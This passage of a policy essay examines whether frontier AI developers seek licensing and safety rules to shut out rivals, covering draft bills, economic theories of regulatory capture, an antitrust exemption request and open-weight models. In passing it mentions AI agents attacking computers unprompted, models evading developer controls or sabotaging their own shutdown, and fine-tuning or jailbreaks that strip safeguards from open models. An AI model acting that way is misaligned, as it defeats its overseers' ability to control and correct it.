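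Anthropic would have accepted pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. The second half of the document proposes ways to make society harder to attack, such as stockpiles and better-protected infrastructure. These measures would not burden Anthropic's competitors. A company that used biological weapons only as a pretext would have little reason to propose them, although a company gives up almost nothing by asking the government to spend money.

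### Hassabis's standards body and Altman's forum

Hassabis and Altman published plans within about five weeks of Amodei's, according to Axios. All three mentioned dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and proposed regulating only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees brokerage firms under federal supervision. An AI version would set standards and review models before release, at first voluntarily. The reviews could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States, which would make them a licence. Industry funding also gives the largest companies an obvious route to influence, though federal oversight is supposed to limit that. Hassabis's rivals praised the idea, including Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya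 Nadella, Elon Musk and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called it "excellent".

Altman's plan, published in the *Financial Times*, returned to the IAEA as a model. He wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies as well as safety standards. Those that failed to comply could lose access to markets and to frontier models. For a company that needs either one, certification would work much like a licence, even if no law called it that. The plan would also reach further than Anthropic's framework, because it covers whole countries. It would put frontier developers in an unusual position, since their own products would be a means of enforcement. Altman had moved a long way back from his 2025 view of government approval.

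### The draft bill that leaked in October

Anthropic's framework was a statement of principles. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend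 on the result.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, argued that the draft was much too weak. He explained that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported, and stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research.

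The June text had listed several of these choices as options, including court enforcement. But it also called for evaluator standards and safeguards against lenient evaluators, and self-certification falls short of that. It is also hard to see how the draft met Anthropic's own condition for pre-emption. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language and said it did not include everything the company wanted. After the criticism, he called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

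The draft is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also fits poorly with the accusation. A company trying to keep rivals out with heavy regulation would want strict auditors and a regulator that could easily refuse a model. Anthropic's lawyers wrote nearly the opposite. Hashim attributes this to the company's wish to protect itself after the government singled it out earlier in the year. That motive is commercial and probably strong, but it leads a company to ask for weak rules.

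### The calls of 30 November 2026

Meanwhile, Anthropic's public position was becoming stricter. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, along with loss of control over AI systems and economic disruption. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards.

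On 30 November Amodei turned his appeal into an outline for legislation, with five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reproduced much of the wording in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that wait. The government could also block the training, internal use or release of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

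The power over training goes well beyond the June framework, which dealt with deployment. In *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), the analyst Michael Parekh called the combination "something close to a license to train". Unlike under a license, companies could train unless a regulator objected, but the difference may be small in practice. Amodei wanted to hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and a company about to spend billions on training would want the agency's answer before it started. Lifland supported the power to block but expected contested judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Such wide discretion would also give companies more to gain from influencing the regulator.

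The duties Amodei proposes apply to "frontier AI companies" and frontier models. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks objected that the costs would not suit "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses build for themselves, but Amodei's wording would exclude most of those models. Sacks's objection is stronger for a mid-sized company that trains its own frontier model, since it would face much the same fixed costs as Anthropic with less revenue to pay them.

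On state laws, Amodei departed from the October draft. He now wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. This had also been the position in June. Anthropic's lobbyists took the October draft to Congress between the essays, so it is unclear whether the essays or the draft reflect what the company is asking for.

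Altman and Brockman published their own appeal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not say where the first limit should fall, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

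That is an agreement among the leading laboratories, not a licence, because it has no enforcer. It also has little to do with weapons, since the stated worry is that people could lose control of their own future. OpenAI did give a competitive reason for common rules. It said it had paused training its most capable models in September at a real cost, and that cautious laboratories should not fall behind. Amodei likewise wanted legislation so that everyone would have to comply. Both companies openly want rules that bind their competitors, mainly each other and the few laboratories of similar size.

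### Amodei's reply to Baker

Amodei defended his record in his August 2026 exchange with Baker, who thought people believed the rumour about Anthropic's ambitions because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Amodei replied that regulation does not always concentrate power, and that fair institutions can spread it, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thought AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, because the best models need so much computing. To support his claim that Anthropic's proposals exempt and favour smaller rivals, he first cited two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047. He said both completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, which was $500 million for SB 53. That is true for most start-ups but slightly overstated. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million, but a smaller developer that trains a model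 above the law's computing threshold must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. The June framework is more generous and places no duties on developers below its revenue and spending thresholds.

Anthropic does propose exempting small rivals, but the claim that it favours them is harder to support from the June text. Anthropic wrote there that an agency should hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, so a challenger that crossed the thresholds would not be held to a lower standard. The fines would grow with global revenue, but the cost of evaluators and six-monthly reports would probably be a greater burden for a company earning $600 million than for Anthropic. Because the exemption ends at the thresholds, it protects firms that are not yet serious competitors.

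Amodei's other examples support him better. He said that Anthropic had urged federal officials to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier. He also cited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from frontier-company employees, which Anthropic read as a call to slow the best models while leaving others free to catch up. The waiting period he proposed in November works the same way, since it applies to a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. If Congress adopted it, it would delay Anthropic but not a company six months behind. The proposal is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out competitors, although it would put no burden on Anthropic until it became law.

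He was less reassuring about open-weight models. He wanted rules that leave room for them while addressing their specific risks, and he supported testing them as they approach the frontier. Testing would therefore begin at about the time an open-weight rival could take customers from Anthropic. The rival could also do the most harm then, so the timing alone does not show whether Anthropic is concerned about harm or competition.

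### What governments did

The first federal rule for frontier models came in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration then resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, and at the end of 2025 he signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws.

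Mythos changed the administration's approach. Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the government a larger role in frontier AI but ruled out mandatory licences. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step and asked the government to go further. Days later the government used its export-control powers against Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline. Axios reported a second intervention that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and described both as improvised regulation.

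The export-control directive is the closest the US government has come to prior restraint on a frontier model. The government issued it under existing law, without a published test, and it applied to the company that critics most often accuse of seeking regulation for its own benefit. It restricted named products but did not create a licensing regime, because no general rule required developers to apply before releasing a model. The directive may help explain why Anthropic's draft bill gave courts so much power over the regulator.

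On 29 September the leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves. Amodei said the accord encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, as he had proposed earlier that month. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to notify regulators, evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but not to wait for approval. China's rules are closer to licensing. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass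 a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Those rules mainly control content, and the American developers did not ask for them.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, compared the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on outside evaluators. Its first version would have displaced state laws on frontier AI, but Trahan's revision drops that provision and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect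 for 18 months.

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It may get a hearing after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the president, whose order ruled out mandatory licences six months earlier, would also have to sign it.

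## How a safety rule can shut out competitors

Premise 2 of the accusation is that the rules developers ask for burden their rivals more than the developers themselves. The United States has never licensed AI models, so nobody can measure how a licence affects competition among AI companies. But economists have studied similar questions in trucking, coal and online advertising, and have explained how a firm can profit from a rule it must also obey.

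### Why a firm might welcome regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitutes for its products or fix its prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. The industry tends to outbid the public because each firm has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to bother learning about the regulation.

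Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. Limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most exposed to competition from trucks.

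In Stigler's terms, a licence for frontier models would control entry, and a restriction on open-weight models would hold back a substitute. But his theory works best when an industry's members want the same thing, and the AI industry is divided. Investors such as Andreessen opposed the licence that Altman requested. A rule that benefits the industry also doesn't necessarily harm the public. For example, licensing doctors raises their incomes and keeps some quacks away from patients.

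Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the federal government, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules attract sincere supporters. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, though Andreessen tells the story about Prohibition. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they could sell liquor on Sundays without competition from the shops. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could accept the bootleggers' support while using the Baptists' moral arguments to justify the law.

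Such an alliance can produce a bad remedy for a real danger. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a case in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Power stations could cut sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. But after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal plants in effect had to install expensive scrubbers whatever coal they burned, so western coal lost much of its advantage. Eastern mining interests had backed this approach alongside environmentalists. Sulphur pollution was harmful, and nobody had to exaggerate it to get the scrubbers. This is the middle version of the accusation against AI developers, and we can test it by asking whether a cheaper or less restrictive rule would have protected the public equally well.

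*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can gain from such a rule. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable from the start, even if the competitor stays in business, because the competitor will sell less or charge more. The firm can gain even when its own costs go up. Suppose a rule adds $1 to an incumbent's cost for each subscription and $5 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $3. The incumbent then earns $2 more on every subscription it still sells.

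That example depends on a cost that grows with the number of customers, such as the cost of a duty to monitor every user. A flat cost of $10 million a year doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, so a rival that pays it has no direct reason to raise its prices. A flat cost shuts out competitors only if it makes some of them close or keeps them from starting.

### What a fixed cost does at different sizes

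Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a safety rule costs every covered developer $10 million a year, and that lawmakers then exempt developers with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

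Without the exemption, the smallest firm would probably close or stay out of the business. The exemption frees it from the whole cost but doesn't help the firm earning $500 million, which still pays a hundred times the share of its revenue that the giant pays.

The exemption also creates a jump in costs at the threshold. A developer whose revenue goes from $499 million to $500 million owes $10 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in revenue, or about $550 million in total, before it is better off than it was just below the threshold. Some firms might postpone growth or sell themselves to a larger company that already complies. Lawmakers could reduce the jump by phasing in the duties or by charging a fee in proportion to revenue.

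Revenue may not be the best measure of the burden for frontier AI, because a company that wants to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI must pay for training first. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, $10 million a year for compliance adds 1%. In that case, the cost of chips does far more than the rule to keep competitors out. If compliance cost $100 million a year, however, it would take 20% of revenue from the firm earning $500 million and 0.2% from the giant, which could decide whether an investor backs the smaller firm. The strength of premise 2 therefore depends heavily on what compliance costs.

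Waiting for approval can hurt a new company more than the cost of complying with a safety rule. An established company can keep selling its existing model while a regulator examines the next one, but a newcomer waiting for approval of its first model has nothing to sell. A shortage of evaluators would make this worse, since large companies could book them first.

### Sacks's objection and the start-ups' complaint

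Sacks objected to Amodei's November proposals on the grounds that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs and start-ups cannot. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he added that a laboratory selling a single family of models can absorb them most easily. The number of models matters because some duties apply to each model rather than to each company. If assessing a model costs $500,000, a company with twenty models pays $10 million, even if together they earn less than a competitor's only model.

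EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks also objected to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. On its own, that threshold would cover developers well behind the leaders. But Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combined it with a test of revenue or research spending, so a firm with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Sacks's argument is therefore weak for small start-ups under that framework, though not for a company slightly above the threshold.

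Start-ups dispute Amodei's claim that the revenue conditions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare small firms, according to Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Frazier (2026) reports this in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, which discusses Amodei's earlier policy essay, but he doesn't give the start-ups' reasons or any figures. He concludes that lawmakers should look at what AI companies actually experience as well as at the text of a bill.

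An exempt firm could still incur costs. It may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and a corporate customer may insist on the same audits that a covered developer provides. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a start-up may lose its exemption when a large company acquires it. Most of these costs should be much smaller than the cost of full compliance. A start-up that pays a lawyer $50,000 to establish that it is exempt has a legitimate complaint, but that cost will not keep it out of the market.

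Neither Sacks's post nor Frazier's article estimates the cost of compliance. A study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) did so for an early draft of the EU's AI Act. They estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay about €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That draft covered AI in uses such as hiring and medical devices, and had no special rules for frontier models. Paying outside evaluators who have an employee's access, and strongly protecting the weights against theft, would probably cost far more. But the European figures show that paperwork alone can cost much less than the $10 million in the example.

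The columnist Erick Erickson argued in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that audits impose a fixed cost that start-ups cannot easily bear, while legal liability grows with what a product does. The distinction is useful, although one large judgment could ruin a start-up. (Erickson said that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, including its conclusion that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture.) The column's claim that Meta is the most exposed competitor is less convincing, because by the column's own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the year before, while Anthropic had yet to make any. No plausible audit fee would drive out Meta, so a rule could threaten its open models only by setting conditions that an open release cannot meet.

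### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. It makes few concessions for small firms, so it is a reasonable test of what happens when a broad rule has no revenue exemption.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for users in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes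 had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months around the same date and reached a similar result. Suppliers in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of important markets, including advertising.

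The effect on mobile apps looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that new app launches fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced the long-run benefit to consumers by about a third. This estimate excludes any benefit from better privacy and depends on the model's assumptions. The fall in apps was measured more directly, but a comparison over time can't completely separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the store.

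These studies support the weak version of the accusation. Large American technology companies had lobbied to soften the GDPR, and some of them gained market share from it anyway. An incumbent can therefore benefit from a rule it opposed, so a benefit to Anthropic or OpenAI would not prove that either company had sought it.

The results are harder to apply to the frontier AI bills. Most app developers are tiny, and the GDPR covered nearly all that had European users. A law with a $500 million threshold would place its main duties on only a handful of companies. The study of websites may be more relevant, because the small suppliers lost business when their customers dropped them. A cautious bank might likewise choose an AI developer that must publish safety reports by law over an exempt start-up that publishes none. The exemption would not prevent this, though the start-up could publish its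 own reports voluntarily.

### What it would take to prove capture

Establishing regulatory capture takes more than evidence that a rule favours large firms. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection of studies of American regulators, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that a researcher who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to challenge, and show that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's. The researcher must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss thought many accusations of capture rested on much weaker evidence, often little more than the fact that an industry had benefited.

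The claim that AI developers have captured American policy through licensing fails this standard because the licence that Altman requested never became law, so policy did not shift. Critics could still accuse developers of attempting capture, as Sacks does when he calls Anthropic's conduct a strategy. To show that the attempt would harm the public, they would have to say how much protection against weapons misuse the public needs. If models give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, strict tests may be in the public interest even if they also enrich Anthropic, but the same tests would be a burden with no benefit if models give almost no help.

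Capture can also weaken rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. An industry may persuade officials to drop a requirement, leave it unenforced or never adopt it. The companies then avoid the cost of complying, and the public goes without the protection. Policy experts who study AI seem to worry about this more than about excessive regulation.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. One cited attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its computing thresholds. Most did not think that industry had already captured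 American AI policy.

The interviews also covered how companies gain influence. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers consider important, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in 9. Agenda-setting fits the accusation quite well, since a company that keeps bioweapons at the top of the agenda has influenced policy before anyone drafts a rule. But a company that constantly talks about competition with China is also setting the agenda. The sample was small, and the interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The counts record what these experts had noticed, so they don't measure how much influence the companies had.

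Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including statements by Andreessen and LeCun, because they seemed to serve the accusers' own interests. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun was working for Meta in 2023, so both had a commercial interest in lighter rules. Anthropic has an interest too, but these interests don't make either side's claims false.

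In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

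All three are arguments for having fewer rules. They are much closer to what Sacks or Andreessen says than to Amodei's call for compulsory tests. However, the total of 249 depends on what journalists chose to report and how the researchers classified it, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Neither study shows that AI companies never seek strict rules to hurt competitors, but both suggest that anyone looking for capture should examine the opponents of regulation at least as carefully as its supporters.

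### The antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the accusation took the form of an antitrust objection. Amodei had proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, and he acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. His argument for slowing down was based less on weapons than on AI that speeds up its own development and on a swarm of AI agents that had attacked computers without being told to. The antitrust objection therefore applies to safety warnings in general.

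The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing companies agree to release better products more slowly, their customers may pay the same price for less. Each company also needs to spend less to keep up with the others. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on this theory. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. A lawsuit is only an allegation, and similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement.

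Sacks, quoted in The Patriot Post, told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made the argument more carefully on 15 September, speaking personally and without naming Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would protect incumbents from challengers, and that adding the exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious".

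Ferguson had a good economic reason to focus on the combination of an exemption and barriers to entry. A cartel by itself helps the competitors outside it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together, any developer that had not joined could continue at full speed and take their customers. The members would need something to hold outsiders back, such as a costly licence. With both the exemption and the barriers, the leading companies could slow down without losing their lead. The main threat would be to customers if the companies got only the exemption, and to challengers if they got only the barriers.

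By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. People who want tighter control of large technology companies also opposed it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies.

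Antitrust specialists tend to think the companies can do a good deal of joint safety work under existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes experts it does not name. Most opposed a congressional exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance from the agencies that enforce it. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them on safety grounds. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional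 Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Court refused to accept safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

The legal question reflects a disagreement about whether competition makes AI safer. Amodei believes commercial pressure can push companies to take more risks. The EU's top antitrust enforcer argued in September that competition reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them. A company may rush its tests to beat a rival, but customers may also leave a company whose model proves unsafe. The risk of losing customers offers little protection against weapons misuse, because the victims of an attack may not be customers of the company whose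 model helped the attacker.

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to enable them. That would make a secret deal on prices harder, but a government board also supervised the airlines Stigler wrote about, and it kept new carriers out for decades. An agreement would pose much less danger to competition than the broad exemption the companies sought if it covered only safety tests and delays for the most capable models, had an expiry date, and ruled out discussion of prices or customers.

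## Whether the rules would hamper open-weight models

Premise 2 also includes the claim that the rules would burden open-weight rivals most. For developers as rich as Meta and Nvidia, the danger is a requirement that no model with published weights can meet. A rule can impose such a requirement without mentioning open weights.

### Why the same rule binds an open release harder

A law could require every developer to detect users who seek help with weapons, keep its model's safeguards in place, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. The developer of a closed model can do all this from its own servers, but a developer that publishes the weights can no longer do any of it.

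The developer never sees requests to a downloaded copy, so it cannot spot suspicious patterns in them. Users can also train the model on examples of it answering questions it used to refuse, until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists this kind of retraining, along with jailbreaks, as a way around built-in safeguards. A developer that finds a problem after release can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or make users switch.

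Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies that defend open weights conceded in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The difference matters most in a safety test that can block a release. An evaluator of a closed model can give credit for filters that screen requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. With an open-weight model, the evaluator has to assume that someone will remove the refusals and run the model without a filter. A model that gives no real help with a weapon, even without safeguards, passes whether it is open or closed. If it gives a lot of help without safeguards, it may still pass as a closed model with good safeguards but fail as an open one.

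Such a test would favour closed developers, but only because the open version is more dangerous. A critic who calls this advantage unfair has to show either that the models lack the dangerous ability (premise 4) or that a milder condition would protect the public equally well.

### An open release under Anthropic's framework

If an American company above the thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 framework wanted to publish the weights of its best model, it could write the reports and hire the evaluator much as a closed developer would. But it would have trouble with the rules on security and on models already in use.

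Anthropic wants developers to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders, because a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". The imagined company can do this only until it releases its weights to everyone. Read strictly, the duty to protect weights forbids that release, since the framework makes no exception for weights that a developer chooses to publish, but a more lenient reading is that the duty covers only theft. The framework's list of safety incidents supports the lenient reading, because it includes the removal of weights only when it is unauthorised. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by limiting the duty to unpublished weights.

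A bigger obstacle is that the agency could, in extreme cases, order a developer to restrict access to a model it has already released. A developer that keeps its weights private can obey, as Anthropic showed by switching off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The imagined company could close its own paid service, delete its download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it could do nothing about the copies on users' machines.

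The agency could also bar a developer from releasing more covered models until it had corrected a violation. If the violation is that a dangerous model is in use, an open-weight developer may never be able to correct it. In the worst case, one bad release could keep the company out of the frontier market permanently. A cautious company would probably not take that risk, and a regulator who knows that an order will fail after release has a strong reason to intervene before it.

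Anthropic did include some protection for open models. The agency could not disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities, so it could not reject a model merely for being open. But one ground for intervention is a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", and safeguards that users can remove will count for little. The agency could therefore reject an open release on its evaluation record alone.

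### Two bills in Congress

A shutdown requirement can be compatible with open weights. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

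The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) leaves out most open-weight releases, though it does not exempt them by name. It covers only companies that run a model or a system built on it, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only publishes weights does not offer a hosted service. A cloud company that earned enough from running someone else's open-weight model would have to comply, but it could do so by switching off its own servers. By contrast, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts the debate this provoked about the effect on open-source development.

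The Kill Switch Act leaves some uncertainty about open-weight models. Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to the model. Such a developer would have to comply once its revenue from the model reached $500 million, but the bill does not specify whether shutting the model down includes copies that others have downloaded. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking into account how developers make their weights available. A later Secretary could use that power to extend the law to open releases.

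The bill is also mainly about AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. Its emergency powers apply after events such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. It would not cover a terrorist running a downloaded model. So the bill is a good counterexample to the claim that every shutdown rule forbids open weights, but it avoids the conflict partly because it doesn't address the misuse of downloaded models.

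The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, removes the ambiguity in Anthropic's security rule by requiring developers to secure only "nonpublic" weights. It also lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That seems reasonable, since an assessment of the closed version may have relied on safeguards that disappear when the developer publishes the weights.

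The bill is less clear about a model that is no more dangerous than those already free to download. It defines catastrophic risk partly as help with weapons "that is not publicly available", which might exclude help that a free model already gives. But it excludes public information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). If regulators relied on that exclusion, an American company could not defend an open release by pointing out that a Chinese model already provides the same information. The rule would then block the American model with very little gain in safety.

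### Kimi K3 and Ball's post

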